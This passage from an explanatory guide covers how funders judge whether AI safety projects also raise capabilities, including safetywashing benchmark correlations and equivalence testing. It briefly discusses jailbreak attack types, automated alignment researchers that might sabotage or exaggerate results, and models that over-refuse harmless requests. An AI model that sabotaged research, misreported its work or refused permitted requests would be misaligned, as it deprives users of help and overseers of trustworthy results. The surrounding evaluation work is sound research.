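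Not everyone who worked on RLHF relied on this defence. One critic, commenting on Christiano's essay on the subject, recalled researchers arguing instead that the work might well not happen without them. Anyone who argues this has to count the project's full harm as well as its full value. Christiano held that someone would certainly have developed RLHF, and that the benefit of doing it early was an earlier start on the harder problems that follow.

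A project's commercial and safety results can also differ in how soon they would have appeared without it. Developers have strong reasons to produce whatever makes a product sell, so they would probably have reached the commercial result soon anyway. They have weaker reasons to find out whether the same method fails when a model is trying to deceive its overseers, so that finding might otherwise have taken years. Screeners should therefore estimate separately how much sooner the project brings each result.

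### Do small speed-ups add up?

The AI safety company Conjecture rejects the whole defence in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. It argues that few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may go unused for a long time. It adds that progress is roughly exponential for a while, so a small push now has large consequences later, and that these pushes would quickly add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way.

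The claim about exponentials is weaker than it looks, because a one-time increase in AI ability brings every later danger level forward by the same amount of time. Suppose ability doubles every year and a project raises it by 5 percent today. Ability is then 5 percent higher at every later date, and the absolute gap keeps growing. But AI reaches any given danger level only log₂(1.05) years, or about 26 days, earlier, which is the time the field would have needed to gain that 5 percent itself. This is true whether the danger level is two years away or twenty. A reply to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* made this argument and noted that the supposedly small increase in the post's graph was equivalent to a third to a half of all the time remaining.

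Another commenter wondered whether the rule would fail if growth were faster than exponential. The rule still holds as long as the pace of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, because the project then moves the field along a path it was going to follow anyway, and the time saved stays the same. The time saved can be larger if the project attracts money or people that would otherwise have stayed away, and smaller if progress also depends on things with their own schedule, such as the construction of chip factories.

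Christiano's estimate addresses the worry that many small speed-ups add up, because it covers all safety researchers together. If 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent, which over ten years would bring a milestone forward by less than about five weeks. Even 10 percent more people working directly on capabilities might speed up progress by only about 3 percent, since researchers get in one another's way and computing power is also a limit. He described this as a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn.

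An average can also hide a few very influential projects. One commenter told Christiano that safety researchers have some of the most valuable ideas in the field, and gave Christiano's early work on human feedback as a prime example. Christiano replied that such ideas mostly don't matter much to progress, because the field persistently underrates spending more money on bigger models. To the extent that people concerned about safety had sped up AI, he thought they had done so almost entirely by correcting that mistake, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Training GPT-3 was a deliberate advance in capabilities, and a screener could recognise it as one without asking whether developers would want the result. The dispute over RLHF depends on evidence about how it changed models and products.

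A separate defence is that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. If researchers leave an easy improvement unused (an overhang), someone may add it suddenly when models are much more powerful. Christiano gave an example in which making AI look a year more advanced today brings the overall timeline forward by only half a year, because other parts of progress still take time. If a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth twice as much to safety as a year now, the later slowdown offsets the earlier speedup. He didn't claim that it does, and thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful on balance.

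Conjecture objects that using up an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities. It cites chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning in steps. A small group of hobbyists knew about the technique for years before it became popular, and Conjecture thinks the delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano thought the delay had almost no effect, because the technique became popular around the time models became good enough to benefit from it. Neither side had measurements. The overhang argument gives screeners a reason to discount the harm from a simple idea that many people are close to finding, but it is a poor reason to look for such ideas.

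### Automating safety research

By August 2026 Anthropic was working on automated alignment researchers, AI systems that carry out safety research. Few results would be in greater demand among AI developers. A system that can design experiments, write code and interpret results for a safety team can do the same for the team that trains the next model, which usually has more computing power to give it.

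Whether automating AI research helps safety more than capabilities is partly an empirical question. Chan and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that nobody knows whether AI tools raise the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. They recommend that companies find out by testing AI systems on both kinds of research task and by surveying staff. Randomised trials that compare people with AI systems are a more expensive option. A safety team that builds an automated researcher could run the tests on both kinds of task at little expense before it releases anything.

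Another approach is to improve the skills that safety research needs most. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2020s forum post, discusses a project to make language models better at conceptual reasoning, which roughly means reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check, as in philosophy. The people behind the project believe this helps safety more than it helps capabilities research. This is plausible, because a good deal of safety research lacks the scores that much capabilities research can aim at. But reasoning is a general capability, and a model that can judge arguments when nobody can check the answer would be useful to anyone choosing between research directions. The project therefore meets at most the looser standard, and the case for it depends on showing that safety gains more.

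Leading AI developers already plan to automate AI research, so a safety team probably can't prevent it and may not hasten it much. The team can still influence whether the automated researchers are trustworthy and how early they work on safety problems. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports slowing down AI but argues that serious work on making automated alignment researchers safe is well worth doing. This suggests that a safety team should look for ways to check whether an automated researcher is sabotaging or exaggerating its results, which is a narrower project than building a better automated researcher. Developers would want these checks too, but they might otherwise develop them late.

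### Three projects

Suppose a funder has three proposals about AI agents. The first would train agents to look for mistakes in their own plans before they act. The second would build a scanner for the hidden behaviours called Trojans. The third would train agents to stay within the permissions that a user has given them, at a time when a developer is holding back an agent because it doesn't. The funder's estimates are as follows:

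| Step | Checking plans | Trojan scanner | Staying within permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would use it? | Teams that train models | Security staff | Product and safety teams |
| What for? | A stronger agent | Passing an audit | Releasing the blocked agent |
| Would they produce it anyway? | Yes, within two months | Perhaps, in two years | A rougher version within a month, an equal one a year after that |

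A developer would want the results of all three projects, so that question alone doesn't help the funder choose between them. The steps make it easy to tell the first two apart. Plan checking improves planning, which is a general capability, and developers are about to do it anyway, so the project would do a little harm and a little good while taking up the team's time. The scanner has a narrow purpose, and the project would produce it two years early. The funder should reject the first project and support the second, provided the scanner can find Trojans that its own builders didn't plant.

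The third proposal is harder to judge. It would let the developer release its agent a month early, and a strict screener would reject it for that reason. Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 actions a month that exceed its permissions. The developer's own rough version would stop 800 of them, and the proposed method would stop 980. Without the project, the developer releases the agent after a month, and 200 such actions get through in each of the next 12 months, for a total of 2,400. With the project, the developer releases it immediately, and 20 get through in each of 13 months, for a total of 260, including 20 from the extra month. The funder has to weigh the 2,140 actions prevented against however much an extra month of revenue speeds up the next model.

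Now suppose the method works only in the developer's tests and stops just 100 of the 1,000 actions in real use. If the developer believes the problem is solved and drops its own version, 900 get through each month for 13 months, a total of 11,700. The funder would have filled in the table the same way for this method, because the developer wants both methods for the same reason and would release its agent on the same day with either.

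A funder who rejected everything that helps a product reach the market would avoid that mistake, but would also have to reject lie detectors, defences against misuse and better calibration once they worked well enough for companies to rely on them. The funder could support the Trojan scanner at first, but would have to reject it once a large customer refused to buy unscanned models.

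## Checking whether a safety benchmark only tracks general ability

A team that has chosen a sound problem still needs a score to show progress on it, and a funder needs one to compare proposals. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, anyone who trains a larger model can report a safety result. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting a gain in general capabilities as progress in safety. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because people tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and grant applicants describe their work in terms that funders like.

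Ren and colleagues propose collecting scores from many existing models and checking whether the same models do well on both the safety benchmark and tests of general ability.

### The procedure

Ren and colleagues ran 26 chat models with publicly available weights on 12 benchmarks of general ability. These include MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school math word problems), and tests of logic, medicine and common sense. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

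Raw scores aren't comparable across columns, since 50 percent may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another. The researchers therefore subtract each column's average from its scores and divide by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Every column then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Next they reduce the 12 columns to one number for each model. Principal component analysis finds the weights that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary most from model to model. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise one could enlarge the differences just by enlarging the weights. The weighted sum, called the first principal component, is the model's capabilities score. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about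 3.5. The actual scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest model, a Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

This number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the table, so it is a reasonable summary of general ability for those models. The scores are relative, so adding or dropping a model changes all of them. Anyone who repeats the procedure should also check the sign, because the software may return a component on which the weakest models score highest.

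In the last step, the researchers express the safety benchmark's results so that a higher number always means safer, for example by counting failed attacks. They then rank the models by safety and by capabilities score and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The result is the benchmark's capabilities correlation. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage, so 78.7% means a correlation of 0.787.

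To decide what counts as a high correlation, they looked at tests widely agreed to measure similar things. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The 12 ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They treat correlations below 40% as low, by convention.

Another check doesn't depend on the choice of ability benchmarks. It correlates safety scores with the amount of computing used in training, which could be found or estimated for 21 of the 26 models. Most of the results were close to the correlations with the capabilities score. For MT-Bench, which tests how well models hold a conversation, the correlation was 78.7% with the capabilities score and 79.8% with training computing.

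### Two benchmarks worked by hand

Suppose the team working on truthful answers has five models and two candidate benchmarks. The first counts correct answers, and the second measures how often a model admits ignorance on questions it would otherwise get wrong. In the table, the most capable model has capability rank 5, the safest has safety rank 5, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

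| Model | Capability rank | Rank on correct answers | *d*² | Rank on admitting ignorance | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| X | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 4 | | 26 |

With *n* models and no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). For five models, the denominator is 120. The first benchmark's correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, and the second's is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. The team should prefer the second, since a better score on it is unlikely to come from greater general ability alone.

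Five models are far too few for a real decision. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, eight give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a benchmark with no relation to ability would reach 0.8 by chance about one time in 15.

### The 2024 results

Besides the 26 chat models, Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to general ability. The results that matter most to a screener are these:

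| Area | Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | not tested |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| Oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| Jailbreaks | Human-written attacks | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| Jailbreaks | Attacks refined by a language model (TAP) | −42.8% | −78.7% |
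| Jailbreaks | Computed strings of text (GCG) | −28.4% | −61.5% |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −92.5% |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% | −90.8% |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, cyberattacks | −86.0% | −88.4% |

The preference benchmarks behave almost like ability tests. In Chatbot Arena, the public votes between the answers of two anonymous models, and in MT-Bench, a language model grades conversations by standards meant to match human taste. A more capable model does better on both, even if no one has made it safer.

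TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the models that avoid misconceptions are mostly the ones that know more. When chat models write their own answers and GPT-4o judges only whether those answers are true, the correlation with general ability falls to 32.8%, because a model can then score by declining to comment. The correlation rises to 72.9% if the answers must also be informative. The team with the truthful-answers project would therefore reach a different conclusion from the same questions depending on how it scored "I don't know".

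Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Researchers in the area often use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. Both measure general ability when used to test a model.

Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into doing what its developers trained it to refuse. The score is the share of attacks that fail, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models resisted somewhat less well. Ren and colleagues consider these correlations low and conclude that jailbreak benchmarks measure something other than ability. But the correlations for base models were −61.5% to −79.2%, which are not low. A likely reason is that base models have had no training in refusal, so a weak one passes the test mainly by failing to write coherent harmful text.

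WMDP's strong negative correlation with general capabilities follows almost from its definition. It is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its safety score rises as the model gets more answers wrong. Models that know more biology in general also know more dangerous biology. A developer can't pass off a larger model as progress on this benchmark, but could improve the score by releasing a less capable one. A strong negative correlation is therefore as much a warning as a strong positive one. This also applies to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's own opinions back to them, where the correlation for chat models was −66.8%.

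### Why two calibration scores disagree

Calibration gives the clearest case of a safety metric that also reflects general ability. Ren and colleagues correlated each calibration metric with the models' accuracy on the same questions rather than with the capabilities score. On MMLU, chat models' Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while their root mean square (RMS) calibration error correlated at only 20.1%. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%, respectively.

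The reason is algebraic. Sort a model's answers by its stated confidence *c*, and let *a* be the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Averaged over all answers,

Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

The first term is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second term, called refinement, does not contain *c* and depends only on how often the model is right.

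In the earlier table on Brier scores, model A has no calibration error and a refinement term of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model B gets 0 + 0.09 = 0.09, and model C, with its calibration gap of 10 points, gets 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The refinement term easily outweighs the calibration term. Raising accuracy from 50 to 90 percent lowers the refinement term by 0.16, and a model would need a calibration gap of 40 points to cancel that improvement.

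The 20.1% figure is less certain than the algebra. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation between RMS calibration error and accuracy was 47.9% for chat models, above the 40% threshold. Adjusting each model's confidence with a single scaling number, the calibration method described earlier, lowered the correlation to −7.0%. RMS calibration error separates calibration from accuracy much better than the Brier score does, but a team should still measure the correlation on its own questions.

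### How much 26 models can show

A correlation from 26 models is a rough estimate of the correlation across a very large number of similar models. A standard way to get a 95 percent interval is to convert the correlation *r* to ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert back. For *r* = 0.40 and *n* = 26, that gives 0.424 ± 0.409, or an interval from about 0.01 to 0.68. A benchmark whose measured correlation is exactly on the line between low and high could thus be almost unrelated to ability, or about as closely correlated with it as the ability benchmarks are with one another. With 53 models, the interval is still 0.15 to 0.60.

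Applied to the 2024 results, the same formula separates the firm findings from the doubtful ones:

| Benchmark (chat models) | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| RMS calibration error, MMLU | 0.20 | −0.20 to 0.55 |
| Jailbreaks, GCG | −0.28 | −0.60 to 0.12 |
| Jailbreaks, TAP | −0.43 | −0.70 to −0.05 |
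| WMDP, biology | −0.88 | −0.94 to −0.74 |

The low correlations are much less certain than the strong ones, which would hold under almost any reasonable objection to the sample. This is a problem because a benchmark's designers hope to report a low correlation.

These intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes that the models are independent. The 26 chat models come from eight developers, and eight of the models belong to the Qwen1.5 family. Those eight have similar training and differ mainly in size, so the eighth adds less information than a first model from a new developer would.

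*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows how badly a small sample of models can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between MMLU and one of the safety scores fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

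### A rating of the benchmark, not of the project

The test rates a benchmark, but a project that uses the benchmark may deserve a better or worse rating. Suppose model C is right 90 percent of the time, and a team retrains it to state 90 percent confidence instead of 80 without changing its accuracy. Its Brier score improves from 0.10 to 0.09, entirely because of better calibration. Brier score tracks accuracy almost perfectly across models, but it is a sound metric here because the team held accuracy fixed.

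Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but they doubt that researchers will keep to that use once a metric becomes popular. Early research on how image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that corrected for a classifier's general accuracy, and later work drifted to metrics that didn't. They therefore want benchmarks designed to exclude general ability, as RMS calibration error mostly does. They acknowledge that researchers in out-of-distribution detection still commonly hold the model fixed. A screener can usually tell from the project plan whether the team intends to compare methods on one model or to compare its new model with older ones, and so doesn't have to settle whether such habits last.

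The distinction matters most for oversight. In a typical experiment, researchers might hold a model fixed and measure how often people who don't know the answers to GPQA questions reach the right ones with its help. The result depends on the method of supervision, even though a model's own GPQA score measures ability. Ren and colleagues reply that much of the work has in practice become a search for better scores on mathematics and question answering. Both can be true, so a screener has to look at what each project measures.

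A low correlation between a safety benchmark and general ability doesn't show that a project leaves general capabilities unchanged. A developer could train a new model on more data, add refusal training, and report that more jailbreaks now fail. Ren and colleagues rate this kind of benchmark as distinct from general ability, but the project would still have advanced general capabilities. Only testing the model's general capabilities with and without the method can show whether the project advanced them.

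A high correlation also does not prove that greater ability caused the better safety scores. Companies that can afford large models may also spend more on safety training. Some of the correlation would then reflect who built the model, and a company that scaled up without the safety training would not get that part of the improvement.

### Low correlation is not quality

A low capabilities correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would also have a correlation near zero. This limitation is easy to forget once people cite the figure as a credential.

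One of the agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined shows how the test can favour the wrong metric. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. There are several ways to score the labels:

| Metric | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU (20 models) | Score for a trivial program |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, the official metric | Finding the unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 | 0.69 for always answering "unsafe" |
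| Balanced accuracy | Labelling both kinds of record correctly | 0.71 | 0.50 for giving either answer every time |
| Specificity | Labelling the safe records as safe | 0.16 | 1.00 for always answering "safe" |

Only specificity falls below the 40% line, and a program can get a perfect score on it without reading anything. Trivial programs can also do well on the official metric, where one that always answers "unsafe" beats five of the 21 models tested. Balanced accuracy is the fairest measure of whether a model can recognise danger. It tracks general ability because recognising danger takes some ability, so a designer who picked the metric with the lowest correlation would reject it.

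Scores that measure the same property should also roughly agree. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data from the 2024 study to compare some of the benchmarks that had low capabilities correlations. Many of them barely correlate with one another, apart from the three jailbreak tests. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ranked 12 models on four agent benchmarks and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings agree. They got 0.10, less than the average of about 0.25 for four random rankings.

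Benchmarks can disagree in this way without any of them being bad, because a model can resist jailbreaks but still flatter users, or the reverse. So independence from general ability doesn't show that benchmarks measure a single quality called safety. Each benchmark needs its own evidence that it measures what its name suggests.

Even a good measure of behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent cover only risks that researchers already know about, and that 79 percent rely mainly on pass or fail rates, which ignore how severe a failure is or how often the situation arises. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful requests. People make hateful requests more often,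 so the expected number of harmful answers per million queries is about 11 for self-harm and 69 for hate, a difference that a benchmark's correlation with general ability would not reveal.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

The models in the 2024 study are old, and some of its ability benchmarks are now too easy. GPT-4o, which Ren and colleagues tested separately, scored 100 percent on one of the 12 benchmarks and about 95 percent on two others, so those three can hardly distinguish it from stronger models. A screener repeating the procedure today needs harder ability tests.

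The closest large follow-up is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026). They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable, including four on which the best model scored barely higher than a mid-ranked model. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and averaged the rank correlations within and between groups, rather than calculating a single capabilities score. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole model families, which deals with the Qwen problem.

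Their results support the main claim of the 2024 study. For ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with others in their own group. The correlation with ability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse. The findings held when they analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 later ones separately. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were exceptions. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

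In 2024, Ren and colleagues judged bias benchmarks mostly distinct from general ability, but one part of a benchmark called BBQ had a 76.8% correlation with it. BBQ describes a situation and asks a question, such as which of two people is strong, that the text may not answer. Desai and colleagues confirm that accuracy on BBQ behaves more like accuracy on a reasoning test than on other bias tests, because a model can choose the stereotyped answer through prejudice or through careless reading. They add that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. A favourable rating for a whole area therefore doesn't show that a particular benchmark in it is distinct from general ability.

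They also found that a benchmark's scoring format, such as multiple choice or a language model acting as judge, predicted its correlation with capabilities about twice as strongly as the concept it claims to measure did. Part of a high correlation may therefore come from comparing one multiple-choice test with a dozen others. Format can't explain everything, since TruthfulQA's correlation was still 72.9% when models wrote their answers and the answers had to be informative.

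In newer tests of jailbreak resistance, the correlation between safety and general ability is still fairly weak, but it is no longer negative. Wang and colleagues tested models with harmful requests inside three published jailbreak prompts. Safety correlated with a combined MMLU and GPQA score at +0.08 among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and at +0.34 (interval 0.03 to 0.60) in a wider set of 41. The attacks and models differ from those of the 2024 study, so the change of sign may mean little. It could also mean that developers now give their most capable models the most refusal training. Ren and colleagues foresaw such changes and advised remeasuring the correlations whenever training techniques change.

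GPQA was designed for experiments on oversight, but by 2026 researchers were using it as a standard measure of ability, as in that combined score. This supports the 2024 rating of GPQA better than repeating the original calculation would.

Neither of the two larger 2026 studies repeated the calibration tests. The rating of RMS calibration error needs repeating because it varied so much from one set of questions to another. The Brier result doesn't, since the formula is the same for any model. The weapons result should hold as long as developers leave hazardous knowledge in their models. If they began removing it from the strongest ones, the negative correlation would weaken, which would be a sign of success.

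### Judging a reported correlation

Suppose a research group applies for funding to improve a new benchmark for honest agents and reports a capabilities correlation of 0.25. The funder first asks how many models the group tested. If it tested nine, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 0.78, which is too wide for the figure to be useful evidence either way. If the group then tests 40 models and gets 0.25 again, the interval narrows to −0.07 to 0.52. The benchmark probably doesn't measure only general ability, though the funder can't rule out a moderate correlation. The extra tests needn't cost much, because Desai and colleagues have published their models' scores, and the group can run its benchmark on some of the same models.

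The funder should then ask for the score of a program that gives the same answer every time, and for the correlation in base models as well as chat models if the agents come in both forms. The hardest request to meet is for evidence that the benchmark agrees with some other measure of honesty after allowing for ability. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of check on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. They ranked the models on AgentHarm and on the jailbreak test, removed from each ranking the part that general ability predicted, and correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled by developer. Both tests measure willingness to go along with harmful requests, so agreement was expected, but a benchmark of random numbers would have failed this check.

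## Measuring a method's effect on safety and on general ability

Once a team has a working method, it can measure the method's effects on safety and on general ability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. They want researchers to find out whether a method *can be used* to increase general capabilities, while most teams check only whether it did so in their own experiment.

### Gains above the trend

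One example is a plot of anomaly detection against ImageNet accuracy. It measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomalous image as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The trend predicts that even a classifier with perfect accuracy would reach an AUROC of only about 88%, so it would still put about 12 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order. A better detector would have to score above the trend line.

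To measure the lift, a team needs a baseline and the slope of the trend. Suppose the baseline classifier has 76 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 70, and that among ordinary classifiers each extra point of accuracy comes with 0.75 points of AUROC. A classifier with accuracy *a* should then score 70 + 0.75 × (*a* − 76), which gives 88 at perfect accuracy. Three teams start from the baseline and try different methods:

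| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC predicted by the trend | Gain above trend | AUROC gain ÷ accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 73 | 73 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| B | 76 | 76 | 70 | 6 | 6/0, undefined |
| C | 80 | 78 | 73 | 5 | 8/4 = 2 |

Method A produced a better classifier, and its detector improved exactly as much as it would have with any other equally accurate classifier. Method C produced the best detector of the three, and its team could accurately report a gain of 8 points, but 3 of those came from the better classifier. Method B's detector is worse than C's, but it has the largest gain above trend.

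The teams have to estimate the slope, and an error would change C's gain above trend. The gain would fall to 4 if the true slope were 1, and rise to 6, equal to B's, if it were 0.5. B's gain is 6 whatever the slope, because its accuracy didn't change. So a team can make a firmer claim about safety if it holds general ability fixed.

The team should fit the trend line to models without special safety training, some weaker and some stronger than the baseline. If safety-trained models are included, the line will already reflect some of the progress the team wants to measure. If ordinary classifiers typically land within 3 points of the line, a new classifier 2 points above it is within the normal scatter, so the result isn't evidence that the method improved safety. Comparing the new classifier with its own baseline also helps, because if the baseline was already 2 points above the line, that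 accounts for the whole difference.

### Why the ratio is a poor rule

Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest that researchers improve, "so to speak", a safety-capabilities ratio. A screener who calculated this ratio and funded the project with the highest one would often choose badly, though the ratio is fine as a figure of speech for balance.

The ratio is undefined for method B, which has the largest gain above trend. For method A, as for anything that moves along the trend, the ratio equals the slope, so a screener needs to compare a ratio with the slope to interpret it. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, method C's ratio of 2 would mean no gain above trend.

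Very small changes in accuracy also produce large ratios. A method that moved the baseline to 76.1 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 70.5 would have a ratio of 5 and rank above method C, though its gain above trend is only 0.4 points. A method that lowered accuracy to 72 percent and AUROC to 62 would have a ratio of −8/−4 = 2, the same as method C. It is better to report the safety gain above trend and the change in general ability separately.

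### Balance or avoidance

Methods B and C both improve the balance between safety and general ability. Only B avoids a capabilities externality, so C would fail the stricter standard.

The argument for accepting C is that its 5-point gain is a real improvement in safety. If nobody has found a method like B, rejecting C gives up that gain to avoid an increase in accuracy that the rest of the field might reach within months. Teams that fear any increase in general ability may also make the opposite mistake of choosing methods that make the model slightly worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to reduce the loss of capabilities that safety features cause, because developers will weigh drawbacks and benefits when deciding which features to include.

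One reason to insist on B is that its benefit is clearer. C's total effect depends on whether its extra accuracy helps or harms safety, and someone, usually on the team that developed C, has to decide how many points of accuracy a point of safety is worth. Whatever improved C's accuracy may also work without the part that improved detection, and other developers could then use it alone.

Avoidance works well for choosing between methods. If B and C would take similar effort, a team should develop B. Balance is the more sensible test for a method that already exists and has no neutral alternative, provided its gain above trend remains positive under a pessimistic estimate of the slope. C meets this condition because its gain would disappear only if the slope reached 2.

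### Setting up the comparison

For a fair comparison, the team makes two copies of one base model, applies the safety method to one, gives the other the same amount of training on ordinary data, and tests both against the original. Without this control, the team may credit its method with improvements that any extra training would have brought. The team should also put equal effort into finding good settings for each copy, because a team that tries 50 versions of its own method and one version of the control will usually find a difference.

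Tests of general ability should cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and long tasks, because the same training can improve some of these and worsen others. The team also needs to test the model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, to check for excessive refusal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods for small open models. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark of harmful requests, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while those that passed closed 28.6 percent. One model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests, against a required minimum of 58 percent.

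Scoring rules must stay the same throughout. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored the same model output with two different rules for extracting the final answer, and the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

The comparison should also include cost and speed, since efficiency counts as a general capability and costs can make a neutral method less attractive. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that adding a separate monitor to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, lowered its MMLU score by 0.4 points. Most of the loss was on law and medicine questions, because the monitor sometimes treated an exam question as a real patient asking for advice. A version of the open model Qwen3-4B that had received safety training directly lost 9 percent on MMLU and 10.6 points on a test of following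 instructions over several turns. The monitor preserves far more ability, but the developer has to pay to run it on every conversation.

Results can change with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes how Rathi and Radford removed medical text, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The filter worked better on larger models. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Testing only the smallest models would have badly underestimated the effect.

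Their unit is also useful for measuring externalities. A gain of 3 points means different things on different benchmarks, but a screener can interpret a gain equal to that from 20 percent more training compute. Rathi and Radford also varied how strictly they filtered, removing from 3 to 50 percent of the text, and plotted the loss of medical ability against the loss of ability in biology, a neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. Readers learn more from such a curve than from the result at one setting, which a team may have picked because it looked best.

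### When "no change" is a finding

A team that wants to call its method capabilities-neutral has to show that the method didn't change general ability. Many papers compare scores with and without the method, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that general ability is unchanged. But a small test rarely finds a significant difference, even when a real one exists.

The remedy is to set an equivalence margin before the experiment, the largest change the team would still count as no change, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Suppose the team working on truthful answers trains its model to admit ignorance and sets a margin of 2 percentage points. It gives both versions of the model the same 2,000 general questions, all unrelated to admitting ignorance. The trained model gets 60 questions wrong that the original got right, and 70 right that the original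 got wrong. The score has risen by 10 questions, or 0.5 percentage points.

The uncertainty depends on the 130 questions where the versions differ, which are 6.5 percent of the total. The standard error is about √0.065/√2000, or 0.57 points. The usual test for equivalence is whether a 90 percent interval fits inside the margin. Here the interval is 0.5 ± 0.94, or −0.4 to 1.4, so the team can claim equivalence. With 200 questions and the same rates of change, the interval would run from −2.5 to 3.5. The team would still have found no significant change, but it couldn't have ruled out a gain of 3 points.

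Singh gives a formula for planning the number of questions:

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*d* / *m*)²

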